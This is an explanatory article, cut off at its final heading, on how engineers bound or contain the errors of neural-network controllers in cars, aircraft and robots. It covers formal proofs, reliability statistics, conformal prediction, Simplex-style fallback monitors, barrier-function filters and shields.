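Cruise control must be safe for the whole journey, however long it is. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) achieve this by proving a property of a single step that still holds however many times the step is repeated. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about programs that control physical motion. An engineer uses it to prove, without reference to a network, that a rule for choosing commands is safe. The rule defines which commands are allowed in each state, and usually allows many.

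Suppose the car that has to stop for an obstacle has no half-second brake delay and chooses an acceleration once a second. At a speed of v m/s, it can stop if at least v²/10 metres remain, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The rule allows any acceleration that leaves the car still able to stop a second later. At 20 m/s and 62 m from the obstacle, the car may hold its speed, because a second later it will have 42 m left and need 40 m. It may not accelerate at 3 m/s², because a second later it would be going at 23 m/s with 40.5 m left and would need 52.9 m.

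A condition that every allowed command preserves is called an invariant. Here the invariant describes the recoverable set. The remaining question about the network is an open-loop one, whether its command is allowed in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it is, the car is still in such a state after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The analysis never has to compute a second step, so errors do not accumulate.

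Teuber and colleagues applied this to a car following another that drives at constant speed. They trained one network with two layers of 64 ReLUs and another with four layers. Each analysis took 53 to 144 seconds on a laptop processor. The larger network was unsafe for about 3 percent of its inputs. The program listed all the unsafe regions, and after two rounds of extra training in those regions, the network was safe except at very small distances.

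Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools on the cruise-control problem. The best took 711 seconds to prove 0.009 percent of the states safe for a tenth of a second, and the other three were inconclusive. The researchers' own program took 70 seconds to prove all of the states safe for unlimited time. They ran the other tools themselves, and the tools' developers might have found better settings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

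Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to eight networks from a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises climbing or descending. Each network had six layers of 45 neurons. For an intruder in level flight, they proved that two of the networks give safe climb and descent advice, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their unsafe regions took three to four and a half hours per network. Just after advising a climb, one network reversed its advice and caused a near-collision six seconds later.

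Such a proof requires someone to first find the rule and its invariant and prove them safe. This is textbook physics for a car in a single lane, but for a walking robot it may be harder than training the network.

### The sizes now within reach

Verification programs compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and running out of time carried no penalty. The program α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors, came first out of 13, as it had in 2025.

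The problems include the ACAS Xu networks and far larger ones, such as vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Proofs about image classifiers are less demanding than the networks' size suggests. The program typically has to show only that one image keeps its label when the pixels change by less than some small amount, whereas a controller needs a proof for every state it may meet.

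The networks tested on that harder question are still small. The controllers described above have 13 to 320 hidden neurons and at most seven inputs. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. For larger networks, NNV, one of the competing tools, also offers a mode that gives only a probabilistic bound.

### What the proofs depend on

Every closed-loop proof applies to equations that model the physical system. The stopping rule above assumes brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s every second. If a wet road reduces this to 3 m/s, the car needs 67 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the proof no longer applies to the car. An engineer can prove safety for every braking rate from 3 to 5, but the car will then brake early even on dry roads. Assumptions about other traffic matter as much. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found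 counterexamples for the vertical system too.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows that a tiny rounding error can break a proof. In its example, a robot drives towards a wall and may choose any forward speed that does not take it past the wall before its next decision. This rule is provably safe in exact arithmetic, but a robot touching the wall must choose a speed of exactly zero, and the slightest error can push it through. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem, but leaving more room does not, because small errors can use up any margin over time.

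The cruise-control rule from the 2024 work had a similar flaw, since it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. The 2025 work repaired the rule and proved a network with 256 ReLUs safe for acceleration errors of up to 1.0. This raised the checking time from two minutes to just over nine. Software then took an hour and a half to produce a version of the network that runs on a chip and keeps its rounding errors below that limit.

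Verification programs also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that it does not guarantee correct results. The organisers of the 2026 competition had to specify the exact software version used to check counterexamples, because an input very close to the limit can violate a property in one implementation and satisfy it in another.

The main obstacle to proving bounds for a network that reads camera images is that nobody has a formula for the correct output, and faster programs would not change that. The cruise-control network's inputs are a distance and a speed, and physics determines which accelerations are safe. Proving an error bound for a network that estimates distance from an image would require a formula that turns pixels into the true distance, and if engineers had such a formula, they wouldn't need the network.

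For images, proofs mostly establish stability, meaning that small changes to a given picture do not change the output much. A stable network can still be wrong, for example by placing a lorry at 80 m when it is at 40 m, in every similar picture. The proof also covers only pictures that are nearly identical, pixel by pixel, to ones someone has checked, so it does not extend to the same lorry in rain or a metre further to the left.

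## Bounds estimated from tests and data

Engineers who cannot prove an error bound for a vision network can still test it. They choose an error size that would be dangerous, such as overestimating a distance by 5 m, and count how often the network exceeds it. If the network never exceeds it in a long test, such errors are probably rare. The result is a probabilistic bound, which can replace a proved one wherever a small risk is acceptable. How small a risk engineers can demonstrate depends mainly on how much testing they can do.

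### Three divided by the length of the test

If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, and it is smaller at higher rates. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A test of 1,000 hours without a failure supports a limit of 0.003 failures per hour, or one every 333 hours. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

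*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. The 95 percent is not the probability that the rate is below the limit.

The same rule also applies to separate trials. If the distance network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, its error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. At ten images a second, an error rate at that limit would mean one error about every five and a half minutes.

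Safety requirements can be far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Supporting that figure would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to accumulate. The requirement is still reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

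### Why software cannot test its way out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

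Programmers can also fix each fault they find and extrapolate the drop in failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Engineers also can't simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, because such programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

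Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t / (t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the assessor would need to see a billion hours without failure before the chance of a billion more was even.

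A strong prior belief would help, but it needs evidence of its own. That evidence could come from the development method's record. If all n earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the eleventh product falls short is still 1 in 12.

Computers have become much faster since then, and developers can simulate far more operation than they could observe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has shifted the limits, which they never proposed as fixed. But the longer the simulated test, the more its result depends on the correctness of the simulator and the program that checks the output. For a vision network, the simulated images must also provoke the same errors as real ones. Bensalem and colleagues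 warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily a realistic one. A billion simulated hours can bound the failure rate in the simulator, but someone still has to show that the bound applies on the road.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

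Designers can also avoid needing such reliable software. In 1993, British nuclear guidelines did not allow safety-critical software to be assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also relied on separate, redundant safety mechanisms. Testing to support that figure is feasible, since 30,000 demands without a failure are enough by the 3/n rule.

### What prior evidence can add

Few assessors can describe their prior beliefs in full. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below this target", and then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it.

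Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the monitor's failure probability per decision is at most g = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it is below some looser limit b. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 percent of belief sits just above b. After n decisions without a failure, the assessor's confidence is

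0.9e^(−gn) / (0.9e^(−gn) + 0.1e^(−bn))

This reaches 95 percent when n is about 0.75/(b − g). For a limit of one failure in a billion decisions, n is 840 million, compared with 3 billion under the 3/n rule. Strong prior confidence therefore reduces the testing by almost three quarters, which is useful but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. At ten decisions a second, this limit still allows one failure every 28,000 hours.

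*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests, more hopefully, that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing self-driving cars need to a feasible amount. That confidence is hard to justify for a neural network. Assessors can sometimes argue that a short protection program is simple enough to contain no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for self-driving software because such software relies on imperfect machine learning, and Bensalem and colleagues note that neural network failures are too easy to find for anyone to believe a network might be perfect.

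The results can also be fragile. In one version of Salako and Muhammad's calculation, a single failure reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no amount of further testing restores it. This happens because the log distinguishes false alarms from missed dangers, and the assessor has no evidence against the possibility that a good monitor would almost never fail in the way just observed. If the log records only that a failure occurred, and not its type, the same assessor can regain confidence after a finite number of good decisions. Less information thus leads to a more favourable verdict, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerous.

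Even a detailed log may not show whether the network made an error. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, so the failure count depends on their model of the other road users.

### Conformal prediction

The tests described so far fix the size of an error and estimate how often the network exceeds it. Conformal prediction works the other way round: the engineer chooses an acceptable frequency, and the data supply the size. For the distance network, the steps are:

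1. Collect images that played no part in training, and measure the true distance in each. Nine images are enough for an illustration.
2. Compute the network's errors and sort them: 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 4.7 m.
3. Choose how often the bound should hold, say 80 percent of the time. Multiply this by the number of images plus one, and round up if necessary: 0.8 × 10 = 8.
4. Use the eighth smallest error, 2.0 m, as the bound.

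The error on the next image will then be at most 2.0 m with a probability of at least 80 percent. If the new error and the nine old ones all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 2.0 m. This holds regardless of how the network works or what pattern its errors follow.

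A 90 percent bound would be the ninth error, 4.7 m. For 95 percent, step 3 gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite bound. In general, a bound that may fail with probability α needs at least 1/α − 1 measurements. A risk of one in a billion would require almost a billion measurements, so conformal prediction does not overcome the limits of testing.

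The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the ten errors is equally likely. Independent samples from the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive frames from one drive are not, because each closely resembles the one before. Researchers can instead treat each drive as one sample and record only its largest error. But if the calibration drives took place in sunshine and the next one is in fog, the guarantee no longer applies.

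Even with exchangeable data, the bound can be less reliable in some conditions than in others. If fog makes up a tenth of both the calibration images and the later ones, an 80 percent bound might hold for 88 percent of the clear images and only 8 percent of the foggy ones. The 80 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the bound from one particular set may hold less often. A larger margin reduces this risk. With 1,000 samples and a 90 percent target, the basic method uses the 901st smallest error as the bound. A standard correction uses the 939th, which gives 95 percent confidence that the bound from this particular set reaches the target.

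A control system can also use conformal bounds to decide when to override a network. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that must not spill a bottle. A calibrated threshold determines when a fallback controller takes over, so that the probability of accepting a short sequence of actions that causes a spill is at most α. This bound assumes exchangeable trajectories and would not apply to a controller that keeps proposing actions until one passes.

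### A controller that changes its own data

A conformal bound changes the system's data once it is part of the control loop, as a trained network does. For example, a car with a larger safety margin takes a different route, and people nearby may react differently to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes this effect for safety controllers in general.

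Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, measured how much damage this can do. They simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away faster the closer the car gets. The car's software predicts that the pedestrian will walk straight. The car must stay at least 0.8 units of length from the pedestrian, so it keeps that distance plus a margin r from the predicted path. The researchers wanted the pedestrian to stay within r of the prediction in 90 percent of runs. They planned the car's route repeatedly, simulating 1,000 runs with each plan.

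Calibrating the margin r once, with a pedestrian who ignored the car, gave a value of about 0.54. Once the pedestrian reacted to the car, coverage (the share of runs within the margin) fell to almost zero. Recalibrating after each plan and using the result directly for the next one also gave almost zero coverage at first, and coverage recovered only when the plans stopped changing much. The researchers' own method adds an allowance to r for how far a change of plan could move the pedestrian. It kept coverage at the 90 percent target throughout, and r settled at about 0.78.

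A pedestrian can leave the predicted region without being hit, particularly when moving away from the car. The simpler methods did lose the guarantee. In a second simulation, where a drone flew among five others, recalibration without the allowance worked well and every method avoided collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions and so had little need to react to changes in the first drone's plan.

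The allowance requires a limit on how strongly others react to the car. In the simulation, the researchers wrote the pedestrian's equations themselves. For real pedestrians, someone would have to estimate the limit from data, which replaces the unknown prediction error with another unknown, how strongly people react to the car.

### Weighting errors by the expected inputs

A test set may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Engineers can correct for this by estimating an error rate for each kind and weighting it by how often that kind occurs in use. Suppose a network errs on 0.1 percent of images in dry daylight, 1 percent in rain and 20 percent in fog, and these conditions make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of driving. Its overall error rate is

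0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0038

If fog rises to 10 percent of driving and daylight falls to 81 percent, the rate becomes 0.0217, nearly six times as high, although the network is the same.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this with much finer categories. They divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They use operating data to estimate the operational profile, which is the probability that the next input falls in each cell. They then test the network on random inputs from each cell and record the share it misclassifies. Multiplying the two numbers for each cell and adding the products gives an estimate of the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. This makes local stability, which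 is all that most proofs about images establish, part of a claim about the network's overall reliability.

The researchers tried the model on three artificial datasets of points in a square, using 62,500 cells for two of them and 250,000 for the third. The estimated error probabilities were 0.49, 0.83 and 0.52 percent. The networks' ordinary error rates on test data were higher, at 1.8, 8.0 and 0.79 percent.

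One possible reason is that, in cells with no labelled data, the model treats the network's most common answer as the correct label, assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout an unlabelled cell therefore gets a perfect score there.

Other assumptions are also hard to check. The operating data must represent future use, but developers often balance training data so that rare classes appear as often as common ones. Inputs must be spread evenly within each cell, and the estimates for different cells must be independent. For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few features, estimate the operational profile from those, and check only a random sample of cells. The final figure is still an error rate and does not bound the size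 of any error.

### The comparison with people

Society lets people drive even though they have no proven error bounds either. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human drivers set a very high standard. It estimates that they make one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, based on a rough American figure of one traffic death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. A similar estimate for airline pilots is one in a billion. The best networks for reading handwritten digits made about one error in 1,000. According to the post, machine-learning benchmarks reward good average performance, while driving requires good worst-case performance.

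A commenter on the same page objects that classifying accurately is different from avoiding catastrophe. People may already be worse than networks at recognising an image in under a second, but they avoid accidents by acting cautiously when unsure, for example by slowing down for something on the road that they don't understand. Another commenter adds that later decisions can correct most wrong ones.

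The objection is sound. An error in reading a digit is final, whereas a driver who misjudges a distance usually has time to notice. The count of decisions is also arbitrary. A car that processes ten images a second at 20 m/s handles about 800 per mile, and counting each as a decision would make it look eight times as reliable as the post's formula does, with the same number of deaths. The human figure also depends on brakes, crash barriers and road design. Deaths or injuries per mile are a fairer comparison because they measure the whole system on both sides. The post's point about average and worst-case performance still holds.

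Some of its examples are out of date. It describes Google's self-driving project as still not deployed at large scale after thirteen years, but the project, now called Waymo, has since become a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities. This makes the comparison per mile possible. By the 3/n rule, showing a death rate below one per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive that far in two years. The result would apply to the roads they used and the software they ran, and developers are likely to change the software in that time.

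The first commenter also suggests that a digit-reading network could become thousands of times more reliable by answering "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2 percent of images. Another doubts that networks can identify those images well enough. Even if they can, a car travelling at 20 m/s still needs a command when its network has no reliable answer, so something else has to choose a safe one.

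## Overriding the network with a simpler verified controller

David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 January 2024, argues that people should stop thinking of AI models as software. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can look for the faulty instruction and correct it. A trained network is a huge set of numbers that no human chose, and its developers have no specification of what it should and should not do.

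In the comments, Gerald Monroe replied from a systems engineering perspective that every component of an embedded control system has some chance of failing, and designers plan for this. His example was Tesla's Cybertruck, whose steering has two motors with duplicate controllers, data links and power supplies. Engineers can measure a neural network's confidence and whether its input resembles the training data. An outer layer of ordinary software can use these measurements to shut the network down when the risk is high, or to revert to a safer policy such as applying the brakes.

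Manheim answered that such a system constrains the AI but does not control it, and questioned whether engineers build these systems as carefully as Monroe assumed. A few weeks later, in *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim conceded that AI is software in the sense that a human body is chemistry, but maintained that people need different concepts to understand AI.

Manheim is right that surrounding a network with software does not make the network easier to understand. But an engineer who has to guarantee that a car will not hit a stationary obstacle does not need to understand the network. A constraint is enough, provided that it holds whatever the network does. This gives a reply to the argument that one component without a known error bound leaves the whole system without a guarantee:

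1. A fallback controller, simple enough to verify, can keep the system safe from any state in the recoverable set.
2. A monitor, also verified, lets the network act only if none of the commands it could give would take the system out of that set before the next check.
3. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, and the network cannot prevent this.
4. So the system stays safe whatever the network outputs, and nobody needs to know its error bound.

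The original argument depended on the network's error reaching the actuators in full, and an override prevents that.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is Bubble Sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The other is fast, but too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program first, under the supervision of a small verified program that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. The supervisor then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

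A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the correct one. Sha's solution is to have a monitor check where the command would take the system. The monitor rejects the command if it might take the system beyond what the simple controller can handle, and accepts it otherwise. It can therefore accept a poor command, and the car may drive badly, but the car stays in a state from which the simple controller can recover it.

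This design is called the Simplex architecture, and it is older than the present use of neural networks. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) used it to introduce new control software while a system was running, and demonstrated it on a process for making semiconductors. Sha presented the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. In *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, Kloos and Majumdar consider the case where the trusted controller is the old one, which takes over again if its unverified replacement is about to break a safety condition.

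Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. A secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot fainted in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft (5,200 m) to under 8,000 ft (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. As the instructor, flying nearby, shouted "recover" over the radio for the third time, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 ft (900 m) above the ground. The system had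 to predict only the aircraft's path, so it didn't need an estimate of how often pilots faint.

Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" as the general name for designs in which a monitor and a backup controller constrain an unverified controller. They point out that a more complex main controller does not make the safety mechanism harder to check, and that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the check. This is a considerable advantage with neural networks, which developers retrain often. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer even for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models, which are far too big to verify directly.

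### When the fallback has to take over

For the car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle, a designer would proceed as follows:

1. Define the safe set. Here it contains every state in which the gap to the obstacle is greater than zero.
2. Choose a fallback controller. Here it closes the throttle and brakes as hard as possible until the car stops.
3. Work out the recoverable set. Here it contains every state in which the gap is larger than the stopping distance, 0.5v + v²/10.
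4. Work out how far the network could move the car between one check and the next, and let it act only if the car would still be in the recoverable set afterwards.

Suppose the monitor checks the car every 0.1 s and the car can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the worst thing the network can do before the next check is accelerate as hard as possible. The car then covers 2.0 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. From that speed it travels 0.5 × 20.2 = 10.1 m before the brakes take hold and another 20.2² / 10 = 40.8 m while slowing down. The fallback must therefore take over when the gap falls below

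2.0 + 10.1 + 40.8 = 52.9 m

This is 2.9 m more than the car needs to stop from 20 m/s. The extra distance depends on how often the monitor checks:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Takeover with checks every 0.1 s | Takeover with checks every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 16.5 m | 31.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 52.9 m | 80.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 109.3 m | 149.4 m |

A designer who left out the look-ahead might set the monitor to override the network only when the gap falls to 50 m. But if the car were just over 50 m away at one check, the network would stay in control and could accelerate until the next. The car would then be 48 m away and moving at 20.2 m/s, and even full braking would end in a collision at about 5 m/s.

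The 52.9 m rule ignores which command the network has issued. Rules of this kind shrink the recoverable set by the most that any command could change the state in one step. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) lists this approach alongside two others. If the physical model has no randomness, the monitor can simulate the network's command for one step to find the resulting state. If the model includes uncertainty, the monitor can compute the set of all states that might follow and check whether any lies outside the recoverable set.

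A monitor that checks the network's command can intervene less. If the car is 52.5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and the network commands a constant speed, the car would next be 50.5 m away and need 50 m to stop, so the monitor can allow the command. If the network instead commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would have about 50.5 m left but need 50.9 m, so the monitor must block the command.

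### Why the rule keeps the system safe

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the system starts in the recoverable set and that no single step can take it out. Call the recoverable set R. By definition, R contains no unsafe states, and the fallback controller never takes the system out of it. Suppose the system is in R at some check. There are two cases:

- The monitor lets the network act. It does this only if every possible command leads to a state in R, so the next state is in R.
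- The fallback controller acts. It keeps the system in R, so the next state is again in R.

In both cases the system is in R at the next check, so if it starts in R, it is in R at every check. The car also cannot hit the obstacle between checks. It only moves forward, so if there is a gap at the end of an interval, there was one throughout.

For the proof to work, the state has to include how long ago the braking command was given, as well as the gap and the speed. If full braking is commanded at exactly 50 m and 20 m/s, the car is 48 m away 0.1 s later and still travelling at 20 m/s, because the brakes have not yet taken hold. By the formula in step 3, it still needs 50 m to stop, so it has left R. In fact it needs only 48 m, because 0.4 s of the 0.5 s delay remains.

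The proof does not depend on the network's error. Its only assumption about the network's commands is that they cannot produce an acceleration above 2 m/s², a limit the engine imposes. The designer replaces the unknown error bound E from the earlier lane-keeping calculation with the largest effect any command can have in one step, then ensures that this effect can never accumulate past the point of recovery.

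The proof has the same structure as Teuber and colleagues' unbounded-time proofs for cruise control. But with an override, nobody has to show in advance that the network's command is allowed in every state, which would be impossible for a large network. Instead, the monitor checks each state as it arises, and the fallback acts whenever the check fails.

Engineers must still verify three properties that Sha lists: faults in the complicated software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. The proof also depends on a correct measurement of the state and an accurate model of the physics. Physical faults can change how the controlled system responds and so make the original recoverable set wrong. To deal with them, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second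 trigger, which hands over control when the system's behaviour departs too far from the model, and a fallback controller designed to tolerate such faults.

### Confidence as a trigger

Monroe's outer software responds to the network's output about itself and its input, while a Simplex monitor responds to the physical state, so the two can respond differently to the same situation. If a car is 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s and the network is 99 percent confident that the road is clear, a monitor that checks only confidence does not brake, but a Simplex monitor with a reliable distance sensor does. If an odd shadow lowers the network's confidence when the nearest obstacle is 300 m away, the confidence monitor brakes and the Simplex monitor does not.

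A confidence monitor can also make dangerous errors rarer without ruling them out. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on one image in 1,000, and its confidence is low for 99 percent of those errors. The monitor then misses one dangerous error per 100,000 images. That may be a worthwhile improvement, but it is still a failure rate, and both figures behind it come from tests. Monroe argues that the network will be as reliable in use as it was in training if its weights stay fixed, its simulated training was realistic and its input comes from the same distribution. Any measured error rate depends on these conditions, which makes it hard to rely on. In unfamiliar fog, for example, the network may be wrong with high confidence, and the monitor would miss the error.

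The network's confidence can still help when the physical state does not reveal a danger. A distance sensor shows how far away an object is, but not that the object is a child about to run into the road. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) suggest a monitor that checks the physical state and also looks for uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs. They have not yet tested this combination.

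### Finding the recoverable set

The car's recoverable set comes from a textbook formula. Most systems have no such formula, so the designer has to compute the set another way. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit methods, which compute the set beforehand, from implicit ones, which test individual states while the system is running.

An explicit method often uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number that keeps falling while the fallback controller is running. If all states with a number below 1 are safe, the fallback can keep the system among them, because the number never rises to 1. Such functions are hard to find for complicated systems, and the sets they give may be much smaller than the true recoverable set, in which case the monitor intervenes in states from which the fallback could still recover.

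In an implicit method, the monitor simulates at each check what would happen if the fallback took over from the state the system could be in next. That state counts as recoverable if the simulated system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. A road vehicle could end by stopping in a safe place. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could end by flying in a circle that is free of obstacles.

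A simulation lasting a few seconds can thus establish safety for unlimited time. It also works better when the surroundings change, because the monitor needs only new inputs instead of a new set. But noise and errors in the model make the prediction less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. The simulation also checks the path only at separate moments, so a strict proof has to rule out a violation between them.

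### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor either accepts the network's command or switches control to the fallback. This can make the ride rough, since the car may go from accelerating to full braking within a tenth of a second. If the monitor returns control to the network too readily, it may also switch repeatedly between the two. A safety filter avoids these problems by changing the command only as much as safety requires.

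Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or more in the states the designer wants to stay in and negative in the unsafe ones. For the car, it can be the distance left over after allowing for stopping:

h = gap − v²/10 − 0.5v

At 20 m/s and a gap of 60 m, h is 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 m. The filter allows a command only if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. If 10 m are left over, they may disappear at no more than 10 m/s, and if 1 m is left over, at no more than 1 m/s. The remaining distance can then shrink towards zero but never pass it, because h is always at least its starting value times e^(−t).

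The gap shrinks at the car's speed, so an acceleration of a changes h at the rate

dh/dt = −v − (v/5 + 0.5) × a

At 20 m/s this is −20 − 4.5a. With h at 10, the condition becomes −20 − 4.5a ≥ −10, so a can be no higher than −2.2 m/s². If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter changes it to −2.2 m/s², the closest value that satisfies the condition. If the network outputs a command to brake at 3 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged.

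The car's brakes can always provide the deceleration the filter requires. When h reaches zero at 20 m/s, the condition requires 4.4 m/s², and at any other speed the requirement is also below the 5 m/s² available. The term 0.5v keeps it below that limit and serves here as a safety margin. The calculation assumes that the brakes respond immediately. A strict proof for a car whose brakes take half a second to respond would have to include that delay in the equations.

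The filter acts earlier than the Simplex monitor, but more gently. At 20 m/s, it starts to reduce a request for 2 m/s² of acceleration when the gap is 79 m, whereas the monitor allows the full acceleration until 52.9 m and then brakes as hard as possible. The designer can make the filter wait until 55.8 m by using the condition dh/dt ≥ −5h, but it then has less distance to increase the braking.

If the system takes a single command, the filter only has to compare two numbers. A drone or a robot arm takes several commands at once, and many combinations may satisfy the condition. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step, typically to find the allowed combination with the smallest squared difference from the network's output.

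The guarantee depends on h and on the equations of motion. Phan and colleagues mention a filter that learns from data how the commands affect the safety condition, and point out that it therefore has no formal guarantee. With this filter, safety depends on an unknown error in the filter instead of one in the network.

### Shields for systems with separate states

In a system with a finite number of separate states, a program called a shield can find the recoverable set by working backwards from the unsafe states. Suppose a robot on a track moves up to three cells per step and can change its speed by only one cell per step. If it is moving at speed 3 with two cells left before a wall, it can slow to 2, which uses up both cells. On the next step it can slow only to 1, so it hits the wall. The shield therefore excludes "two cells left, speed 3" from the recoverable set, even though the robot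 has not yet hit the wall in that state.

It then looks for states in which every available action leads to a lost state, marks those too, and continues until it finds no more. All remaining states are recoverable. For example, if the robot has five cells left at speed 3, the shield forbids it to keep that speed, because it would then have two cells left at speed 3. The shield does allow it to slow to 2. A shield can give the network a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards.

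The shield requires no knowledge of the network, but it needs a model of how the system moves and a precise definition of what is unsafe. Phan and colleagues note that systems with continuous states, such as cars, must first be simplified to a finite number of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Retraining a network behind an override

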